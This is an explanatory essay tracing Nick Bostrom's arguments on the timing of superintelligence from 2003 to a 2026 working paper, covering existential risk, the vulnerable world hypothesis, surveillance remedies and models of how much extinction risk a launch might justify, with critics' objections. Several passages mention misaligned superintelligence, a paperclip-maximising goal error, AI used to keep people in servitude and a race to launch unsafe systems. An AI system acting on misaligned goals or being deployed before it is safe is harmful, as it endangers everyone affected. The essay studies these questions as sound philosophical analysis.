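# Nick Bostrom on when to build superintelligence, from "Astronomical Waste" (2003) to "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026)

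## What did Bostrom say about speed and safety between 2003 and 2014?

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. Much of his work concerns technologies that could transform or end human civilization. Since 2003 he has written several times about how fast humanity should develop them, most recently in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he calculates when to launch such a system.

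In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom defined superintelligence, in effect, as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good at only one game. The scientific community can do things no single scientist can, but it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect; nobody can hold a conversation with it, for example. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that could never fall might therefore count as an existential catastrophe, even if it didn't kill everyone.

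Bostrom's conclusions about timing depend heavily on whose welfare a person thinks matters. The impersonal perspective counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live, including people who will exist only if we act in certain ways, so creating an extra happy life is a gain. The person-affecting perspective counts the interests of existing people and gives no weight to bringing new people into existence. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a slightly wider version of the person-affecting perspective, which also counts people who will come to exist whatever we decide. Suppose a policy made extinction a little less likely but delayed a cure for ageing by eighty years. That policy could be excellent from the impersonal perspective, but it looks much worse from the person-affecting one, since most of the people whose interests count would die before the cure arrived.

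### What a second of delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) points out that stars are burning through energy that an advanced civilization could use to support people with lives worth living. Each year of delay before humanity spreads into space means fewer such lives, and he estimates how many.

Bostrom starts with the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilization might draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, or 10⁵⁵ from the whole supercluster. A human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and Bostrom assumes that a sufficiently detailed computer simulation of a brain would have experiences like ours. The supercluster could therefore run 10³⁸ minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, that is 10³⁸ lives per century. A century has about 3.2 billion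 seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

Many readers will doubt that a simulated person is a person, so Bostrom repeats the calculation for biological humans. If an average star can support 10¹⁰ of them, the supercluster can hold 10²³, and each second of delay loses more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives. He also mentions a much higher published estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century but doesn't rely on it, because it assumes that a civilization could use all the lost energy, and he wants a lower bound. The exact figures don't matter much to him as long as they are huge.

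So far this looks like an argument for speed. If colonizing space one second sooner creates 10²⁹ lives, hardly any other good deed could do as much good, and a utilitarian (someone who judges actions by the total welfare they produce) should apparently devote everything to developing technology faster.

Bostrom thinks this is the wrong lesson because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. Such a delay would waste a tiny fraction of the future, but an existential catastrophe would waste nearly all of it. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

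He does not show how he calculated that figure, but it is easy to reconstruct by assuming that the usable future lasts a billion years. A delay of 10 million years then shortens that future by one percent, and raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100% makes up exactly that loss. If the chance of survival starts lower, one percentage point makes up for a longer delay. Going from 50% to 51% would compensate for a delay of nearly 20 million years, because humanity has only an even chance of reaching the future that the delay shortens.

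*Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar result using an estimate by the researcher Paul Christiano. The cosmos has existed for about 10 billion years, so it would be surprising if its resources were decaying faster than about one part in 10 billion a year. On that estimate, a decade of delay wastes a billionth of everything attainable. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe during the same decade means an expected loss of a thousandth, which is a million times more.

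"Astronomical Waste" therefore concludes, in its best-remembered line, that for standard utilitarians "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. Speed is still enormously valuable in absolute terms, but safety takes priority whenever the two conflict.

### If only existing people count

A critic can accept every number in that argument and still reject it. If colonization starts a second late, the 10²⁹ people who would have lived are not deprived of anything, because they never exist. Someone who thinks we have duties to people but not to possible people will therefore see no loss. This objection is serious because the whole case for letting safety dominate depends on adding up the welfare of people who may never exist, and Bostrom assumes without argument that their welfare counts.

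Bostrom writes that his conclusion doesn't depend on a utilitarian account of a good life. It would also hold on a richer account that values friendship, character or beauty, as long as one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many others are also happy, and future welfare isn't discounted. These conditions can be relaxed a little if some significant part of the good still adds up across people. The argument therefore works for more ethical views, but this doesn't answer the critic, since all these views still count the missing lives as a loss.

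Bostrom gives a better answer in the paper's fourth part, which readers often overlook. There he grants the critic's premise and works out what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. On this view, extinction is bad only because of what it does to people who exist or have existed, and how bad it is depends on what they stood to gain.

Bostrom first considers the case where no one alive in 2003 will live to enjoy the resources of space. Sudden extinction would then cut an average of about 40 years from each of roughly six billion lives. That is a terrible loss, but Bostrom puts it in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk is then one very important cause among several, and which one a person should work on depends on where they can help most.

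He then argues that this supposition is too confident. A breakthrough in life extension, or very rapid progress in machine intelligence, might come within the lifetime of people now living. Because technological forecasts have a poor record, he thinks the chance should not be put below, say, 1%. (This is a reason not to rule the breakthroughs out, which is weaker than evidence that they will come.) One percent of an astronomical benefit could still be astronomical, provided that people can go on benefiting from more resources. Bostrom acknowledges that this condition is open to doubt, since Bill Gates does not seem vastly happier than many people with far less money. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and he sees no clear reason why the value of those must diminish.

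On these assumptions, existing people could be killed by a global catastrophe or die of old age before the benefits arrive. The total utilitarian only has to worry about the catastrophe, since it makes no difference to the total who enjoys the future. For the person-affecting utilitarian, "it is crucial that extant people be saved", so she should put more emphasis on the speed of technological development. She has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against deaths from old age, but Bostrom doesn't say in 2003 how much weight to give each. He also leaves open whether mixed ethical views lead to either conclusion, since that depends on what they add to the utilitarian part.

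### Which invention should come first

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2003, ends with a recommendation that seems at odds with "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom writes that the overall risk seems lowest if humanity builds superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Bostrom takes the danger seriously. The makers of a superintelligence might have it serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team might make a mistake in its goals and end up with a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips. But he thinks that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take the risk at some point. He also expects other dangerous inventions. His main example is advanced nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule and which people could use in war or terrorism. A superintelligence that worked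 as intended could protect us from nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would give us no comparable protection from superintelligence.

Let s be the chance that the arrival of superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe, and n the chance that nanotechnology does. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it removes the danger from nanotechnology, so the total risk is s. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, so the total risk is n + (1 − n)s. With made-up values of 20% for s and 10% for n, developing superintelligence first is safer (a total risk of 20% rather than 28%), even though it is the more dangerous of the two inventions.

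The reason for hurrying is to develop superintelligence before other technologies, such as nanotechnology. If both arrived ten years earlier in the same order, it would be no improvement by this argument. Bostrom writes in an endnote to the 2014 book that the reasoning concerns "the ordering rather than the timing" of events. It is therefore consistent with *Astronomical Waste*, because someone whose only goal is to minimize existential risk can favour an early superintelligence for this reason without valuing speed itself.

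One weakness of the argument is that it treats s as fixed. If waiting makes superintelligence safer, the better order can change. In the example above, it becomes safer to develop nanotechnology first once the extra years bring s down from 20% to below about 11%. Bostrom also concedes in 2014 that coping with nanotechnology might be good practice, since it could force the world to build better institutions before it faces the harder challenge of superintelligence.

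### State risks and step risks

By 2014 Bostrom had come to think that waiting would probably make superintelligence safer. *Superintelligence* is mostly about how such a machine might arise and how people could control it, but Chapter 14 discusses timing, starting from the impersonal perspective.

Bostrom separates two kinds of danger. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. The longer a soldier keeps his head above the parapet, the likelier a sniper is to hit him, and the longer humanity sits on one planet in a world of rival armed states, the greater the chance of an asteroid strike or a nuclear war. A step risk comes from making a transition, and once the transition is over the risk is gone. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running across it twice as fast does not halve the danger. (A forum post, *A Simple Model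 of AGI Deployment Risk*, credits the distinction to this book and notes that the philosopher Toby Ord later wrote of "transition risk" instead.)

Bostrom imagined a lever that speeds up or slows down the world's large-scale development, including its inventions and political upheavals, while everyday life carries on at its normal pace. State risks are a reason to speed up development, provided there is a safer era to reach. Step risks depend mainly on how well prepared humanity is when it takes the step. Bostrom judged that state risk was fairly low at the time. If technology had frozen where it stood, an existential catastrophe within a decade would have been very unlikely, so a ten-year delay would add little risk and might allow valuable preparation.

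Bostrom expected the step risk of superintelligence to decline substantially over several decades. Researchers had only recently recognized the control problem, the problem of making a superintelligence do what its makers intend, and they had found many of their best ideas within the previous ten years or so. More time would allow more progress. It might also let some hopeful trends continue, such as falling violence and better international cooperation, though how much that is worth depends on how optimistic one is. He took all this as "a very strong consideration against extremely early arrival dates", a real departure from "as soon as possible". He had changed his estimate of how much the danger depends on the date, but not whose welfare he was counting.

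That estimate can also be disputed from the other side. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for a reading group on the forum LessWrong, reports that Kenzi Amodei doubts state risk is so low. We see about 10²² stars but no sign of a civilization spreading among them, so something must prevent nearly all of those stars from producing one. If that obstacle lies ahead of us, it probably isn't a runaway superintelligence, because one that colonized space would be as visible as its makers. Amodei concludes that we should worry more about dangers that come before AI, including ones nobody has thought of, and each of those is a reason to wait less. The inference is shaky, since the obstacle may lie behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, but it shows how much Bostrom's preference for delay depends on having a low-risk period in which to prepare.

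Under the heading "The person-affecting perspective favors speed", the book then considers only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom argues that, by default, almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century. A superintelligence that went well could probably restore existing people to health and keep them alive indefinitely. Many risky technologies that look bad from an impersonal perspective, such as faster computer hardware, therefore look good from this one. He thinks that, for existing people, the better chance of living to see the transition to superintelligence probably outweighs any added existential risk.

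An endnote estimates how much extra extinction risk would be worth accepting to get superintelligence a year sooner, an estimate that was missing in 2003. If 1% of people die each year and superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction, bringing it forward by a year might be worth raising the risk to 21%. That figure is approximate. Waiting a year at 20% risk would leave an expected 79.2% (0.99 × 0.80) of today's population alive after the transition, so the exact break-even risk is 20.8%.

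The same note describes how people might keep voting to delay superintelligence forever, although everyone who ever lived would agree that it should have arrived at some point. Deaths are concentrated among the old and frail, so most people's chance of dying next year is well below 1%. If one more year of waiting would cut the risk by a full percentage point, most of them would vote to wait, and next year's majority might do the same. Bostrom doubts that this would happen, because people coordinate too badly to keep up an endless pause.

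He also limits the case for speed. If the risk were great enough and close enough, even existing people would do better to postpone it, whether to live a little longer first or to work on reducing it. *Superintelligence 27* adds that once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by other means, people with a person-affecting view should fear existential risk again, because they would have far more to lose.

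Bostrom still puts safety first in the book's last chapter, where he compares humanity to children playing with a bomb, with no adult in sight and too many children for all of them to put it down. He concludes that our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", is to reduce existential risk and use the resources of the cosmos compassionately. The qualification matters because he had argued fifteen pages earlier that people who take a personal rather than an impersonal perspective have reason to hurry.

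## What did the Vulnerable World Hypothesis add about governance and timing?

The children in Bostrom's comparison are in danger partly because there are too many of them to act together. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom extends that worry to technology in general. He asks what would happen if humanity invented something that let almost anyone cause mass destruction or gave governments strong reasons to cause it. He also asks what institutions civilization would need in order to survive.

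Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

His main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if the US government had closed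 every physics department, physicists would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, after a few cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for having the wrong materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody has the means to put a bomb together.

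The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is his name for today's world order, which has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
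- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes countries cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have widely varying motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He sets the threshold far below extinction because he wants to know what would justify drastic surveillance or a world government, and people might reasonably accept those to prevent a much smaller disaster.

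This is a lower threshold than the existential catastrophes of "Astronomical Waste". If civilization lost 15% of its people and recovered, most of its future might survive. But the loss would be one of the worst events in history for people alive at the time, so someone with a person-affecting view has plenty of reason to worry about black balls.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable, given the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

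### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably devastate civilization. A technology can be harder to use and still create this vulnerability if each attack does more damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

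In Type 2a, powerful actors, usually states, have incentives to do enormous damage. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower could hide missiles in submarines and retaliate after an attack. If some invention had made submarines easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped nearly unharmed. Both sides would then have had a reason to attack, if only from fear that the other would attack first.

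In Type 2b, many people each do a little harm. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that ordinary emissions would warm the world by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or factory owner could devastate civilization, but each would have a reason to keep emitting.

Type 0 is an accident that even a well-coordinated world would cause, because it would underestimate the danger. For example, a physics experiment might start converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroy the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15.

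Before the first nuclear test, scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom supposes that they had instead found a 1% chance of ending all life, and would have needed ten more years to settle the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted the world to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom counts this case as Type 2a, although it resembles Type 0, because rivalry would have caused the disaster as much as bad luck.

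In an endnote, Bostrom gives a race to develop superintelligence as a real-world version of the same problem. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. In 2014 he had asked how long it would be good for humanity to wait, but in a race every developer might agree that waiting was better and still be unable to wait. Delay would then require some form of coordination, although Bostrom warns in 2026 that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

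### What could protect the world

Bostrom considers four remedies, starting with giving up technological development altogether. He counts scientific ideas and ways of organizing people as technology, so this would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He thinks that is unrealistic. It would also itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently and never realize most of its potential.

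A more limited version is differential technological development, a principle he first proposed in 2002. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives first. For instance, scientists could work on monitoring disease outbreaks instead of on laser methods of enriching uranium. The 2003 argument for building superintelligence before nanotechnology also depends on the order of inventions.

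Differential development only works if people can tell which inventions are dangerous before they make them. Bostrom therefore modifies the urn so that the balls have different textures, which give clues to their colours. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom should have developed this idea much further. He proposes a systematic map of possible technologies and their connections, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that researchers can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. To critics who may think the task too complex, he replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. That is a reason to try, but it doesn't show that anyone could have mapped "easy nukes" without also revealing how to make them.

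Scientists sometimes defend dangerous work by saying that somebody else will do it if they don't. Bostrom answers that if their work really made no difference to when the discovery came, it would be a waste of time. If it does bring the discovery forward, even a month could matter, because the world might be at risk every month until it has a defence. He also says that if civilization is getting better at handling dangerous inventions, we may want to delay the riskiest ones, or at least not hurry them. But delay only buys time, and cannot solve the problem if attack remains easier than defence however far technology advances.

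The next remedy is to change people's motives, but Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of potential attackers helps only if the number required falls between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the plausible range covers five orders, the chance is about 6%. Persuasion could help more with Type-2a, where a few governments make all the decisions.

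That leaves preventive policing and global governance. To show what extremely effective policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings and alert a human officer to anything suspicious. The officer can then question the wearer or send police or a drone. At $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how people could misuse the system.

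Surveillance of citizens would not stop a government from launching a nuclear first strike. The world would need an institution that could forbid such attacks and enforce the ban. Conversely, a ban on a dangerous germ would fail if even one country did not police it. Bostrom concludes that policing and global governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue technological development even if the hypothesis is true. They would offer little protection against Type-0 accidents, since by definition a coordinated world would also have gone ahead with the technology that caused them.

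The global governance Bostrom has in mind only has to solve problems that could devastate civilization. It doesn't have to be democratic. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would count.

### Why the institutions would have to come first

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to act if countries waited until a black ball came into view before giving up any privacy or national sovereignty. Throughout the Cold War both superpowers knew that they might be annihilated, yet decades of effort produced only limited nuclear disarmament. Countries need time to understand a problem, negotiate an agreement and build the institutions to enforce it, and a single holdout can delay everyone for decades. A reliable surveillance system would also take many years to build.

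The danger might appear much faster. A biology laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how anyone might use it to kill millions. Bostrom thinks there could be only hours or days of warning, in which case the means of stopping an attack would already have to exist.

This argument is about when to build institutions, and it doesn't by itself give a date for any technology. But if adequate institutions are twenty years away and a black ball is ten years away, humanity has to build the institutions faster or delay the invention.

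Bostrom suggests that states could build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and that building it is a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. He also grants that if a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. By his definition, a permanent tyranny can be an existential catastrophe. So, from the impersonal perspective, a tyranny enabled by these measures could be worse than a disaster that killed 15% of humanity and left the rest to recover.

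Bostrom has three replies. Designers could require permission from several independent parties before the system operates, and could limit what each party sees. A careful project started in calm times might also forestall a more dangerous one started in a panic, reducing the overall risk of totalitarianism. Even if the project did increase that risk, the protection might be worth it. These replies show that building the system could be reasonable, but Bostrom doesn't give the probabilities needed to show that it is, and he declines to judge the overall balance.

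Many readers have nevertheless taken him to be recommending the panopticon. Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against it because cheap vaccines or protective equipment could also stop an engineered pandemic, and because a state with total surveillance might not use it for the public good. A commenter replies that Bostrom only analyses the idea, and that a Type-1 vulnerability is by definition one that ordinary defences fail to stop. The commenter is right about the definition, but that leaves open whether any such technology exists. Another commenter disputes Tabarrok's view that faster progress would help by producing antidotes sooner. Somebody might have to release a virus only once, whereas a vaccine has to reach people everywhere, so inventing both on the same day would not make us safe.

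### Hanson's objection

Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance because they are already well known. The economist Robin Hanson objects to this in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post about an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, arguing that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance in the future should also look for new dangers.

Hanson also says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive. He cites Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend. By one index, an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar. The lack of a strong trend is good evidence against the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable in this way, but weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, because "easy nukes" would have arrived suddenly, without any earlier trend.

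Hanson fears that policies designed for extreme scenarios will be bad policies. Unlikely disasters that call for more governance are hard to weigh against unlikely disasters that call for less. He describes a disaster of the second kind in a companion post, *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*. When one power in a divided world destroys itself, others can take its place, but a world government has no rivals to replace it. Even a small risk adds up. If the chance of self-destruction were 0.1% a year, civilization would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. In the terms Bostrom used in 2014, a world government would remove some state risks and add a new one. A commenter on Hanson's post replies that governments have safeguards against sudden changes of mood, such as fixed terms of office. Good safeguards would reduce the yearly risk, but they would have to reduce it almost to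 zero for civilization to be likely to survive over a very long future.

Ćirković worries that surveillance could also create the enemies it is meant to catch, because oppressive governments radicalize people. His main illustration is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after suffering under the Cultural Revolution. A novel is weak evidence for how large the effect would be. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even doubling the apocalyptic residual would raise Type-1 risk only slightly, for the same reason that halving it would lower the risk only slightly.

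### The bleeding world

So far the main drawbacks of caution have been expense and the loss of privacy and political freedom. In another endnote, Bostrom considers lost time. He thinks technological dangers are probably greater than natural ones, unless the world is already losing potential value at a significant rate during the delay, a possibility he calls the "bleeding world hypothesis".

It could be true for several reasons. The first Bostrom lists is that the evaluator may care a lot about existing people, who are dying of old age. Suffering that better technology would prevent might also be accumulating, for example, or natural disasters might pose a constant risk to civilization.

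This repeats the person-affecting argument of 2003. About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year, so twenty years of ordinary deaths equal the toll of a catastrophe that just meets the 15% threshold in Bostrom's 2019 paper. The catastrophe would be worse, because it would kill many more of the young and might wreck the society that was looking for cures. But someone who cares mainly about existing people still has to count these deaths against a twenty-year delay.

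Such a person could also have a reason to prefer delay. Bostrom says in the main text that, if devastation were unavoidable, many people would want it to happen later, when they and their loved ones might be dead anyway. Whether concern for existing people favours speed therefore depends on what they can expect from the future. Someone who expects to die of old age regardless gains from delaying a disaster, but someone who might live to see a cure for ageing also loses if the cure is delayed. Bostrom doesn't weigh this gain against this loss in the 2019 paper.

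Bostrom had already discussed the two concerns together in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which he, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn first drafted in 2016 and revised in 2018. They ask which goals people with many different values should take more seriously if superintelligence is coming, and they don't defend one ethical theory.

One goal is "expeditious progress", which means a high probability of eventually getting safe superintelligence and getting its benefits soon. They point out that for people who care a lot about their own or their family's survival, a good path may have to be fast enough to save them. People who care very little about the distant future are an exception, and might prefer to postpone superintelligence until they are about to die. Another goal is safety, which calls for reliable methods of making AI behave as intended and conditions that encourage developers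 to be careful.

Bostrom and colleagues also ask for "conditional stabilization", meaning that someone should be able to take drastic measures in time if nothing else could prevent a catastrophic failure of global coordination. These measures might include intensive surveillance or suppressing dangerous knowledge. International institutions usually take years or decades to build, so Bostrom and colleagues want governance that can make and enforce decisions much faster, or else the ability to slow AI down until ordinary institutions can keep up. They don't say how much safety is worth giving up for speed, because that depends on how much a person cares about people now alive living to see the benefits.

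## When should superintelligence be launched, according to the 2026 paper?

Bostrom released *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a working paper in February 2026. In it he estimates how much extinction risk is worth accepting so that fewer people die waiting for superintelligence, a trade-off he had described since 2003.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting perspective, counting only the interests of people alive now, and leaves the impersonal perspective for later work that he says might never get done. He also considers only "mundane" matters, such as illness, ageing and quality of life, and leaves out "arcane" ones, such as whether we live in a simulation. He says the person-affecting perspective may be part of a more plausible view, but doesn't claim that it is correct, and he writes that the analysis doesn't on its own support any policy. Haggstrom, however, in *Full speed ahead*,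 treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Surgery rather than Russian roulette

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades.

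Other critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. But a player could stay safe by putting down the gun. Bostrom thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The patient might die on the operating table. Without the operation, the risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up, and the patient can expect to live only a few more months. Whether to operate, and when, depends on things like how much better life would be afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available.

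Bostrom concludes that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the PDF he writes that this "becomes clear", but in the copy he posted on LessWrong it only "becomes plausible". Both are labelled version 1.0, and the LessWrong copy still had that label in August 2026. The weaker wording is better, because the claim depends on how dangerous a launch would be and how much it would lengthen life, and nobody knows either.

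The comparison is also incomplete because a heart patient consents to a risk to their own life, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people who would refuse. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences and lets a social planner decide. Bostrom answered that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the odds. That's a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who should be allowed to act on it.

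### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it, roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

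If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, expected remaining life with a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than the 40 years expected without one whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. On these assumptions, a launch can raise life expectancy even if it would probably kill everyone.

The limit is much lower if superintelligence does less for health. If people could expect to live 60 more years after a launch instead of 40 without one, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It would rise to 67% if those 60 years were twice as good as life today.

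These limits apply to the risk of human extinction. Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence, one that doesn't do what its makers intend, could be higher, since such a system might not kill everyone. But survival could be worse than death. A commenter on LessWrong worries that powerful people might align AI to themselves and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's calculation gives a failed launch a value of zero, the same as instant death. If failure instead meant 1,400 years as bad as the 1,400 years after a successful launch would be good, the limit would fall from 97% to about 49%.

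Another commenter objects that the argument would justify mass killing. Bostrom notes that the catastrophe probability could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. Judged by average life expectancy, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each would therefore be exactly as good as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone another 1,400 years. Most people would find the first launch monstrous, and the commenter argues that the second is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants.

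Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, not that such a risk is "acceptable". The model leaves out other things that matter, such as how unequally the extra years are distributed. He also said that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes are equivalent.

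He is right about what the number means. But he goes further in the abstract, writing that his models suggest "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". The commenter pointed out that the objection also applies to the models that allow for waiting, since in some of them it is still best to launch at a risk of around a third.

### How long to wait

In reality there is a third option, which is to wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom writes p₀ for the catastrophe probability of a launch today and assumes that it falls by a fixed fraction, g, each year. Meanwhile people face a background hazard, which from the person-affecting perspective is their yearly risk of dying. He sets this at m₀ = 1/40 (2.5%) before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 (about 0.07%) after a successful one. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

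t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where r = −ln(1 − g), which turns the yearly fall in risk into a continuous rate. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

Suppose a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk to 45%, so people who are still alive have a five-point better chance of surviving the launch. But 2.5% of people die during that year. They had a 50% chance of dying in the launch anyway, so the loss is only about 1.25 points (slightly less, since people also get to live that year). Waiting is clearly better, because the five-point gain is much larger than this loss.

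As the risk falls, each further year of waiting removes less of it, and a larger share of the people who die waiting would have survived the launch. The gain from waiting longer equals the loss when the risk reaches about 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years.

If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the first year of waiting gains half a point and loses more than one, so the best choice is to launch immediately, at 50% risk. If research halves the risk every year, it is best to wait about 3.9 years, when the risk is about 3.4%.

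The best wait is longest when progress on safety is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if progress is very fast, the safety work is soon done. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is zero if the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year, and it peaks at about 9.6 years if the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year.

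A higher starting risk can justify waiting even when progress is slow. At 99% risk and 1% progress a year, the best wait is 35.5 years. (A commenter who rebuilt the model found a misprint in the paper's table for 95% risk and 1% progress, where the wait should be about 31.4 years and not 14.3.)

The same commenter asked whether people who repeated the calculation every year would postpone the launch forever. They wouldn't if progress were steady, because the formula in effect sets a level of risk at which to launch. In the main example that level is 18.6%, and recalculating doesn't change it.

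The best wait depends heavily on how long people could expect to live after a launch. If they could expect only 60 years, the 9.4-year wait would become about 19.5 years, because those who died waiting would lose less. The exact length of a very long life matters much less. Several commenters complained that 1,400 years was an arbitrary choice, and Bostrom partly agreed, but replacing it with a billion years only shortens the wait from 9.4 years to 9.1.

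The 2.5% background hazard is a more serious weakness. Only about 0.8% of people die each year. Bostrom's model has three times as many dying in the first year because it spreads deaths evenly over time, while real deaths are concentrated in old age. With a hazard of 0.8%, the formula gives a wait of almost 20 years instead of 9.4. That overestimates the wait, since today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages, but it suggests that the model overstates the harm of short delays.

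### What makes the best date earlier or later

Bostrom then adds several complications. The table shows how long it is best to wait when the starting risk is 50%. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
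| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
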